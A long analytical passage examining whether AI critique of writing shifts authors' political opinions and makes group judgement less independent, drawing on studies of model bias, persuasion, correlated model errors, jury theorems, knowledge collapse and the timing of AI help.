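Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, developed a way to measure the stance of chatbots' writing on political issues. From real chatbot requests, they extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about". Combining every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every issue gives almost 2.5 million prompts. They ran about a quarter of these on eight models available in late 2024, and used one of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, to classify the stance of every answer.

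Each model gave the same kind of answer most of the time, whether balanced or favouring one side, on more than 70 percent of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o mini, for instance, was mostly balanced on 69 issues and mostly took a side on 111. Few people would object to its stance on domestic violence, but it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. On 17 of the 20 issues with data on American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Models from different companies had nearly identical leanings, so an author could not have avoided them by switching chatbots.

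Newer models differ more. Before Sweden's September election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues used the same method in Swedish to test six models on 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). The table shows, for each model, the number of proposals on which at least half of its answers to the supposedly neutral prompts were of one kind.

| Model | Only supportive | Balanced |
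|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2 | 77 |
| Claude | 21 | 31 |
| Gemini | 27 | 43 |
| Mistral | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 11 |
| Grok | 50 | 9 |

No model was mostly opposed to any proposal, which suggests that the prompts themselves produced much of the support. One prompt classed as neutral asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals conflict, so these five models were mostly arguing for whatever the prompt proposed. Grok scored −0.46 on the first and 1.92 on the second, which looks like a conservative leaning.

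*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found the same weakness by comparing template prompts with more natural ones written by Claude. When the imagined user was neutral, the templates exaggerated the model's leaning toward the words inserted into them. The early *IssueBench* figures may suffer less from this, because phrases like "the ethics of abortion" don't propose anything.

Ordinary models therefore favor one side on some issues, though usually less strongly than the assistants in the autocomplete experiments, and which side they favor now depends more on the model. They also follow instructions. In the Swedish study, when the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, every model argued against it at least 97 percent of the time, on average. A model's leaning matters most when the user doesn't specify a direction, and a user who asks "what is wrong with my column?" leaves the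 model to choose which faults to mention.

### From slanted text to slanted criticism

The worry that critique will change authors' opinions in the same way depends on four premises:

1. A model that contributes to somebody's writing can change her opinion.
2. Models lean one way on some disputed questions without instructions to do so.
3. A model's leaning affects which objections it raises to a draft.
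4. Those objections can move an author who has already taken a position and can examine each one.

If all four premises hold, authors who routinely ask models for criticism will tend to drift towards the models' leanings. The experiments on autocomplete support the first premise, and the studies of unprompted writing support the second for some models and issues.

No study has tested the third, but *IssueBench* offers a hint. The more favourably GPT-4o mini wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to make it write a purely critical text. A critic with that tendency would be more lenient towards authors on the side it favours. But the newer models in Sweden readily argued against proposals, so the tendency may have weakened. Researchers could test this by writing pairs of columns, equally good and with matching flaws, for and against the same policies. If a model raised more serious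 objections to one side across many pairs, its leaning would be affecting its criticism.

Critique differs most from autocomplete on the fourth premise. The nurse had reached her conclusion and written 800 words supporting it before the chatbot commented, while Jakesch's participants got suggestions as they composed their first sentences. Taking a position first gives some protection, but not much by itself. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI system with a known bias. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.7 percent of the time. Hackenburg's participants had also rated their agreement before the conversation that changed it. The nurse's opinion may be harder to change, though, because she formed it over years of seeing patients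 miss appointments, while an opinion about faces takes seconds to form.

An author can also see the objections an AI raises. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. By this standard, an honest critique is persuasion. But being visible doesn't make an argument less effective. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation changed people's views far more than the covert arguments did. Seeing the objections gives an author a chance to check them, and so to change her mind for good reasons or refuse to.

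*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Authors may likewise argue less with a model's comments, which would leave more of those comments untested.

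People do not reliably reject a bad argument when they see it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. Later corrections reversed the increase, which suggests that people had believed the theory because of the models' claims and gave it up when those claims were corrected. Instructing the models to say only accurate things made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

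Warnings may work better for visible arguments than they did for autocomplete. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. Perhaps people can apply the warning to each claim as they read an argument, but are too busy writing to do so when autocomplete suggests words mid-sentence. An author who asks a model for objections already knows it will argue against her, so she has had something like this warning.

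The fourth premise is therefore plausible but weaker than the autocomplete results alone suggest. An author who checks every comment, argues back and rejects the false ones is well protected against bad objections, but she can still be misled by a poor selection of valid ones.

### Fair comments that steer

Suppose the nurse estimates in her column that free buses would bring the city $12 million a year in benefits and cost it $10 million in lost fares (these numbers are invented). She supports free buses because the benefits exceed the cost by $2 million. Her draft overlooks six real considerations.

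| What the draft overlooks | Effect on her estimate |
|---|---|
| New passengers would need extra buses | −$2 million |
| Fewer drivers would switch than she assumes | −$1 million |
| Busier buses would need more cleaning and repairs | −$1 million |
| Hospitals would waste less staff time on missed appointments | +$2 million |
| The city could stop maintaining ticket machines | +$1 million |
| Faster boarding would save passengers time | +$1 million |

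If a chatbot makes only the first three comments, her estimated gain of $2 million becomes a loss of $2 million, and she now opposes free buses. If it makes only the last three, her estimated gain rises to $6 million, and she calls for free buses more firmly than before. With all six comments, her estimate would still be a gain of $2 million. Which side she takes can therefore depend on which three comments the chatbot chooses, even if she checks each one and finds it correct, relevant and politely worded.

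The chatbot can steer her without anyone intending it. Tools often limit the number of comments, so some points are left out. Transport reports routinely cover the cost of extra buses, while few people have written about the hospital's wasted hours, so a model may be more likely to raise the buses first. A slight political leaning in the model could have the same effect. Bruinsma and colleagues count such selection and emphasis as a way a model can influence voters, separate from the side it takes, but they measure only which side it takes.

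The nurse seems to have changed her mind as criticism is meant to make people do. She can state her new reasons, and each would pass a fact-check. But her conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that the comments include everything important she had overlooked, and she couldn't justify that assumption if asked. Her case is also hard to fit into Simon's distinction, since she could inspect every reason and nobody deceived her, yet the outcome depended on something she couldn't inspect.

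Human editors also choose which comments to make, and a critic asked only for objections will leave out points in the author's favor. The nurse would hear about extra buses and cleaning, while an opponent of free buses would hear about the hospital and the ticket machines. Both might become less confident, perhaps more than they should if they forgot that they had asked only for objections. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with a model made people less sure of their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that the model could make them surer. An author who remembers asking for a one-sided list can allow for that, but she can't easily allow for a bias in the model, because she doesn't know which comments it would have made otherwise.

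## How a shared critic affects the judgement of a group

Suppose the nurse's chatbot makes the same three comments, all about the costs of free buses, to every columnist in the city. Each comment is sound, so each column becomes more accurate. But the council members who read the columns hear about extra cleaning from every columnist and may never hear about the hospital's wasted hours, because the columnists who might have thought of the hospital spent the evening on cleaning costs. Better columns don't necessarily make a better debate, which also depends on what the participants know between them and whether they make different mistakes, so that they can catch each other's.

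### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to choose the correct one of two answers. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). In a large group, the share of correct votes will probably be close to each voter's chance of being right, and so above one half.

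Suppose eleven columnists each judge whether free buses would reduce traffic downtown, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 11, which is about 0.75.

The majority is therefore right about 75 percent of the time, although no member is right more than 60 percent of the time. With 101 such columnists, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

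Real voters are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because of common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of framing the problem. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this if everyone has read the same misleading press release. A later version of the theorem allows for questions on which the evidence misleads most people. Under its assumptions, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the probability that their shared evidence points the right way.

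An AI critic that all the columnists consult is another common cause.

### Better individuals and a worse group

Suppose the columnists' chatbot is right 70 percent of the time about traffic, and all eleven adopt its answer. Each columnist improves from 60 to 70 percent, but the group falls from 75 to 70 percent because it now has only one opinion. If the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, both the columnists and the group improve to 80 percent. A critic improves the judgement of a group that defers to it completely only if it is more reliable than the group was, not just more reliable than each member.

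Most authors don't defer completely to a chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic model in which an "opinion leader" takes a position and everybody else copies it with some probability. The table applies this model to the eleven columnists, who judge independently whenever they don't follow the chatbot.

| How often each columnist follows the chatbot | Columnist right, 70% chatbot | Majority right, 70% chatbot | Columnist right, 80% chatbot | Majority right, 80% chatbot |
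|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 75.3% | 60% | 75.3% |
| A quarter of the time | 62.5% | 75.5% | 65% | 81.1% |
| Half the time | 65% | 71.5% | 70% | 80.6% |
| Always | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

Following the weaker chatbot half the time already lowers the group's accuracy by almost four points. When that chatbot is wrong, each columnist has only a 30 percent chance of being right, and the majority is nearly always wrong too. Following it a quarter of the time does no harm, because the group uses some of the chatbot's information and keeps most of its independence. With the better chatbot, the group does best when its members follow the advice only sometimes.

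This is moderately good news for critique, since authors reject most comments. The table does not assume that authors can tell good comments from bad ones. If they can, they will follow the critic more often when it is right, and the group should do better than the table shows. However, each columnist's own accuracy keeps rising as she defers more, so a columnist who looks only at her own record has no reason to hold back.

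The comparison favours AI critique more as models improve, provided somebody can check the answer. PAT caught most of the known errors in its test papers, and eleven ordinary readers voting on whether a proof was sound would do much worse. The same goes for the nurse's percentages. A large independent group is much harder to beat (98 percent for the 101 columnists), but such groups hardly exist, because people read the same newspapers.

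Suppose instead that the columnists disagree about whether the city should spend $10 million on free buses or on nurses' pay. The theorem requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't require a grand theory of moral truth, because a standard the society had already settled on would be enough. It says the more common problem is an ambiguous question. The columnists may be judging what would do the most good, what residents want, or what the city owes its poorest people. A chatbot can be 90 percent reliable about traffic, but if people are weighing different things, it has no reliability figure for the $10 million question that could be compared with the group's. If the columnists converge anyway, some residents' priorities may go unheard.

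### How many independent critics a panel is worth

An author might try to avoid relying on one critic by asking ten models. How much this helps depends on how far their errors are correlated, meaning how much they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose each critic's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average error of n critics then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, compared with σ²/n if they were independent. The panel is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent critics, namely

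n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between critics (ρ) is 0.1, ten critics are equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones. At 0.5, ten are equivalent to 1.8 and a thousand to slightly fewer than two, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0 percent of the 1,000 items, the best single model was right on 71.8 percent, and all nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94 percent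 of the items, and the expected number that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

Asking the same model again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. A columnist who asks one model for ten critiques of a draft is therefore getting roughly one critic's opinion.

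A panel's effective size also depends on what is measured. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models counted as only about two when scored right or wrong on tasks of this kind. But people often disagree about such sentences, and when the panel was scored on how well it reproduced the spread of human answers, it was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people. When scored on the variety of ways in which the models departed from human opinion, it was worth between 4.2 and 6.5. In small panels, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones raised the panel's variety by at least a quarter and made its majority vote slightly more accurate.

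Critics can agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two independent critics who are each right 60 percent of the time agree on 52 percent of yes-or-no questions, and two who are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent. The correlation that Baumann and colleagues found between two models' ratings of papers therefore can't go into the formula, because some of it may come from both models recognising good papers. The overlap between AI reviews is ambiguous for the same reason.

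To avoid this problem, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that two models had both got wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered some 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of this may reflect mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on the correct answer and both be marked wrong. To the extent that the errors are real, better models make fewer of them, but an author is less likely to catch those that remain by consulting a second model.

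A panel of critics can still be more useful than its effective number suggests, because an author doesn't have to follow the majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. An author who reads 15 critiques needs only one of them to mention a fault, as long as she recognises it as a fault. People usually recognise the right answer to the card problem with A, K, 4 and 7 when they hear it, but a layperson couldn't tell which of the 15 models to believe on a point of Colombian law.

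### Arguments for diversity and their critics

Much of the case for keeping a group's thinking diverse comes from older research on how groups search for solutions, test theories and make estimates. All of that research has critics.

Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the best-known argument about search, offers a simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, 2,000 points on a circle have random values, and each solver looks for a high value using its own list of three step sizes. A solver with the list 2, 5, 9 checks the point two ahead, then five, then nine, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. Members of a group take turns until none of them can improve on the current point. On average, ten randomly chosen solvers did slightly better than the ten who had done best alone, because the best ten had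 similar lists and got stuck in the same places. The theorem gives conditions under which a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions. Those conditions guarantee that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can carry on. They also make the "best" group effectively many copies of one solver who sometimes gets stuck. The random group's win is therefore unsurprising and tells us little about real committees. Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the best performers often win when neighbouring points have similar values, as in a field where solving one problem teaches people something about the next.

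Thompson's point about copies has less force against a shared AI critic because, although real experts are never copies, writers who consult the same chatbot are consulting copies of one critic. For public argument, the doubtful assumption is that everybody recognises an improvement when somebody proposes one. This is true of values on a circle and mostly true of proofs, but much less true of op-eds.

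Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) also uses a simulation, in this case of a research community. Scientists choose between two treatments, try whichever they think is better and share the results. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a few unlucky results early on can persuade the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities whose members see fewer of one another's results take longer to agree but are more often right when they do. Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and showed that it was correct.

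The disagreement has to be temporary, since scientists who stick to a theory whatever the evidence never settle on the better treatment. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that it helps mainly when the problem is hard, either because the treatments are almost equally good or because data are scarce. An AI critic that tells every author an idea has already failed could have the same effect as the unlucky results that reach every scientist in Zollman's simulation. That would do little harm to debates about whether vaccines cause autism, where the evidence is plentiful, but it could end a debate about free buses before enough cities had tried them.

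*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, and could revise their estimates several times. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average got no more accurate.

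Simon Farrell replied the same year that the individuals had improved. Both findings can be true, because of an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

(error of the average)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the estimates.

Suppose free buses would attract 10,000 new passengers a day, and three columnists guess 4,000, 10,000 and 19,000. Their average is 11,000, so the group is off by 1,000. They compare notes and revise their guesses to 10,500, 11,000 and 11,500. Measured in thousands, the average squared error falls from 39 to about 1.2, so the individual guesses are much better on average. But the variance of the guesses has fallen by the same amount, from 38 to about 0.2, and the group is still off by 1,000. The group may be worse off in one respect, because the range of guesses the council sees has narrowed and no longer includes the true figure.

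Influence can also make a group's average estimate more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that this happened when people saw the estimates of a few peers and nobody was especially influential, because people who were far off tended to revise more than people who were nearly right. When everyone saw the estimate of one central person, the group's estimates moved towards that one, whether or not it was accurate. An AI critic that a whole city consults is in the same position as that central person, although it gives reasons as well as an answer.

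### Many deciders using one algorithm

Even if a shared critic makes a group worse, its members may have no incentive to drop it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows this with a mathematical model of two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own evaluators or a somewhat more accurate algorithm available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but when both use it, both do worse than if neither had. Both firms then underrate the same excellent applicants, whereas with separate evaluators the second firm might notice someone the first had missed.

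Columnists are in a similar position if they compete for an editor's attention. Each may gain by consulting the best model available, even if the opinion page as a whole would be better with eleven different critics.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested a related idea on real résumés. They simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have had no interview at any of the 20 firms (0.75²⁰). With the models' rankings, about 20 percent had none. This exclusion doesn't by itself prove that the models made errors, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and if every model had ranked everyone perfectly, 75 percent would have had no interviews. Kim, Garg and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can be good for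 applicants on average, because applicants whom every firm wants can choose among the firms, and about as many people get jobs in the end.

An AI critic can't exclude anyone from public argument, so the hiring results would apply there only if editors or forums used the same few models to decide what to publish.

### Knowledge collapse

The effects described so far arise within a single debate. Other researchers ask what happens over years, as people learn from texts that AI has influenced and AI learns from those people.

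*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. Each of 25 simulated people can buy a sample from the whole curve or one from AI, which may be cheaper but leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre. They estimate from experience which is the better deal, and their latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between public knowledge and the true curve is 0.09 when both options cost the same, 0.22 when AI is 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when it is half price.

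Peterson assumes that AI is narrow, so the simulation isn't evidence that it is. The assumption is also severe, removing over two-fifths of all there is to know. Real models can give more varied answers when users ask for variety, as the five in *Argument Collapse* did. The effect is minimal when Peterson moves the cut-off to two standard deviations, and it also shrinks when people learn quickly that unusual knowledge has become valuable. Public knowledge keeps getting narrower only if each new generation mistakes the range it inherits for the full range. Otherwise, the tails are thinner but the loss doesn't grow.

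The nurse's patients who miss appointments are an uncommon detail, and she supplies it herself. If a chatbot only criticises her column, that detail stays in unless the chatbot persuades her to cut it. But *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that writing can also become less varied when people write every word themselves but take the substance from a model, as when a film critic asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films. The same thing happens when everyone researching an article reads Google's top results, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

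*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a newer mathematical model in which the danger comes from lost effort. People who work out a problem for themselves learn about their own situation and add a little to what everybody knows. If AI gives them good advice about their situation, they make less effort and shared knowledge shrinks. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises the surprising result that moderately accurate AI can leave society better off, while very accurate AI makes it worse off. Below a certain threshold, knowledge and the incentive to learn can decline together.

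In the example of the eleven columnists, a more reliable critic was always better because the columnists' own judgement stayed the same however much they relied on the chatbot. Whether that example or the model is closer to the truth depends on how much less effort people make when they have AI advice. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the modellers never measure this, and questions their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. Critique should replace less effort than most uses of AI, because the writer produces a draft before asking for it and still has to repair the draft afterwards.

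People may prevent much of the harm by checking what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that a population may gain nothing on average from being able to copy others with little effort, because the more people copy, the fewer are left to notice that the world has changed. The paradox remained when Collins and colleagues added an AI system that tracks the population's average, but it disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could override the AI and learn for themselves.

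### Lock-in through feedback loops

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) combines a mathematical model, a simulation and an observation of real chats. Lock-in here means that a belief becomes dominant and then persists, even if it is false. The mathematical model is based on double counting. Suppose the nurse and many others tell a chatbot that cost keeps people off the bus, and developers train the next version on such conversations. When that version tells her the same thing, she takes it for independent confirmation, though she is partly hearing her own opinion. She becomes surer and tells the chatbot so, and the loop continues.

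Whether the feedback loop leads the group to a false belief depends on how much the users and the AI trust each other. With N − 1 users and one AI, let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's stated belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means full trust. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but becomes confident of something false if it is greater than 1. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to cross that threshold. But Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual may fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from users both work against lock-in.

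In the simulation, 100 copies of a small model played people with opinions on a controversial topic, and another copy played an authority that summarised their opinions back to them. Opinions converged for all four topics tested, usually near one extreme. This shows that the loop can occur when models exchange text as well as in equations, but the result may reflect how that model plays a person more than how people behave.

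Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models on another website. Among messages about morality, politics or religion, the range of concepts narrowed over time for users of GPT-4 and widened for users of GPT-3.5. In both groups the trend turned downwards when a new version of the model arrived, although the result was weaker for one of the three versions and depended on the measure of diversity. They call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops happen. New versions may, for instance, attract different uses.

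An author who asks for objections should be less exposed to this loop than one who asks for an opinion, because an objection is something she didn't say. The risk would return if the chatbot drew its objections from what other users say after reading one another's AI-assisted columns.

### AI in scientific research

The largest set of observations on individual gains and collective narrowing comes from scientists who use AI in their research. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and came to lead research projects 1.37 years sooner. But the AI papers covered a narrower range of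 topics. A sample of them spanned a region of embedding space 4.63 percent narrower than a sample of other papers did. Scientists also engaged with one another 22 percent less around AI papers.

The study compared papers and scientists without assigning anyone to use AI, so ambition or funding could explain part of the individual gains, though the gains persisted among scientists with similar early careers. Most of the AI was older machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than language models. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to the availability of data, since AI is easiest to use where data is already plentiful. An AI critic of op-eds doesn't need a dataset, but it may have a milder version of the same bias and have more information about ridership, which cities publish, than about missed appointments.

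*When AI Meets Science* (2026) supports Hao and colleagues' finding on topics. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among those that didn't. But a narrower range of topics in AI papers doesn't necessarily make science as a whole narrower. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics stayed flat after 2022. In computer science it had been falling since well before ChatGPT. In biomedicine it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but much of the decline came from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions, which more journals now require. Bekkerman and colleagues compared words and technical terms, so they could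 have missed a narrowing in the papers' arguments.

AI can also broaden research. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, supplied structures for many proteins with no known structure. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins whose structures scientists already knew. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also associates AI with more novel research, depending on how scientists use it. AI seems to narrow research when it works best on what people have already studied, and to broaden it when it supplies something whose absence had kept them away from a subject.

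### New authors and common errors

AI feedback appears to help most where criticism from colleagues is hard to get, as it is for many would-be columnists who have no editor. If it lets more people take part, the group can gain even though its members share a critic. Suppose ten more columnists join the original eleven, each also right 60 percent of the time. If all 21 judge independently, their majority is right 83 percent of the time, up from 75. If they follow a chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time, and do so a quarter of the time, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time, still better than the original eleven without a chatbot. But if they follow it half the time, the majority is right only 71 percent of the time, and the ten new columnists have added nothing. Counting right and wrong votes also leaves out things the new columnists may know that the first eleven didn't,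 such as what happens on the last bus at night.

A shared critic can also correct errors that people already have in common. Suppose a misleading press release about traffic has lowered each of the original eleven columnists' chances of being right from 60 to 30 percent. Their majority is then right 8 percent of the time, and adding more columnists who have read the press release would lower that figure further. If a chatbot shows all eleven what is wrong with the press release and they go back to judging for themselves, their majority is again right 75 percent of the time. Eleven human editors might have corrected the error too, unless they had also read the press release.

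## Forms of AI critique that leave authors independent

An AI critic used by all of a city's columnists does least harm when it corrects mistakes and leaves all other judgments to them. How freely they can make those judgments depends partly on when the comments arrive and what form they take.

An author is independent of an AI critic if she forms her own view before reading its critique, can see the reasons behind the critique, and can easily reject it. Her own view gives her something to compare with the critique, and seeing the reasons lets her check them. If she has to argue with the software for twenty minutes to keep a sentence, she will sometimes give up a good one to save time.

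Authors who meet all three conditions can still make the same mistake, so they aren't independent in the statistical sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. A slanted selection of fair comments can also mislead them. But an author who doesn't meet all three is less likely to notice either problem.

### One draft criticised in four ways

Suppose the nurse has finished her column on free buses and asks for help in four different ways.

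| Form of critique | What she gets | What it adds | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow checks | "Your first ridership figure is from 2020." | A fair comparison of years | She may take a clean report as approval of her argument |
| Questions only | "How do you know the fare is what keeps your patients at home?" | A reason to look for evidence that only she has | She may not see what the question is getting at |
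| Open criticism | "People may drive because the bus is slow." | An objection she hadn't considered | The model chooses the objections, perhaps the same ones for everybody |
| Criticism with replacement text | The same objection, plus "A trial on one route would settle the matter." | A quick repair | She and many other authors may paste in the same proposal |

All four forms of critique come after the columnist has written her column, so they meet the first condition, but they differ on the other two. A narrow check, such as one on the year of a figure, takes her a minute to confirm, and it makes columns more alike only by correcting errors. Narrow checks also have the best experimental support, because researchers have counted how many known and planted errors models catch.

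Asking a columnist questions leaves the answers to her, but it can hide the AI critic's reasons. If the model asks how she knows her claim about a fare is true, she can't tell whether a study prompted the question or the model asks every columnist the same thing. A tool could solve this by showing its reason for asking after she has answered. The best evidence for using questions is a trial by Maier and colleagues, in which questions improved people's ideas without making them less diverse, but those were ideas for using car sensors, not public arguments.

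Open criticism tells an author more than a question does and still leaves her to fix the problem. Replacement text makes accepting a comment much easier than rejecting it, because pasting takes a second and rejecting means writing her own sentence. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers edited the paragraphs that AI gave them in less than a quarter of cases.

An author can combine these forms. A sensible order would be to run the checks, answer some questions, and only then ask the AI for objections, telling it not to suggest wording. This suggestion is based on reasoning, since no trial has compared that order with others.

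### Writing first and consulting later

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) is the most direct test of forming a view before using AI. Its 393 American participants imagined sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot that had access to the documents during the first third of the time, during the final third, throughout, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging whether to trust them, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

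| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Early help was useful to people in a hurry but seemed to hold back people who had time to think. The overall reversal is statistically solid, though any single difference in the 30-minute column could be due to chance. A columnist with an hour until her deadline may therefore do worse if she works alone first.

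With 30 minutes, late access also made essays less one-sided. Zhi and colleagues measured the gap between the number of arguments on each side. It averaged 3.42 for people with late access and 4.41 for people with none, although people in both groups made about five arguments each. Eight of the 48 people with late access had written only arguments against the company's offer before they could use the chatbot. They then added an average of about two in its favour, which the chatbot had also mentioned. An even count isn't always better reasoning, because the evidence may favour one side. If everyone's extra arguments come from the same chatbot, each essay can become more balanced while the essays as a group become more alike.

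Nearly a third of the people with late access to AI said they used it for confidence and reassurance. A flattering chatbot will supply both, so the timing matters less if the author doesn't ask for objections.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, had 60 people think of points to support a claim about health, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others had to write three ideas of their own first. Those who wrote first ended up with ideas less similar to the model's (0.65 against 0.90 on a measure of shared vocabulary) and had a stronger sense of authorship (5.0 against 4.0 out of 7). The design accounts for some of the difference in similarity, because the model couldn't have supplied ideas that people wrote before using it. The variety of each person's ideas didn't differ detectably between the groups.

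Neither experiment tested AI criticism of a finished draft. The results are more relevant to people who consult an AI before deciding what to say.

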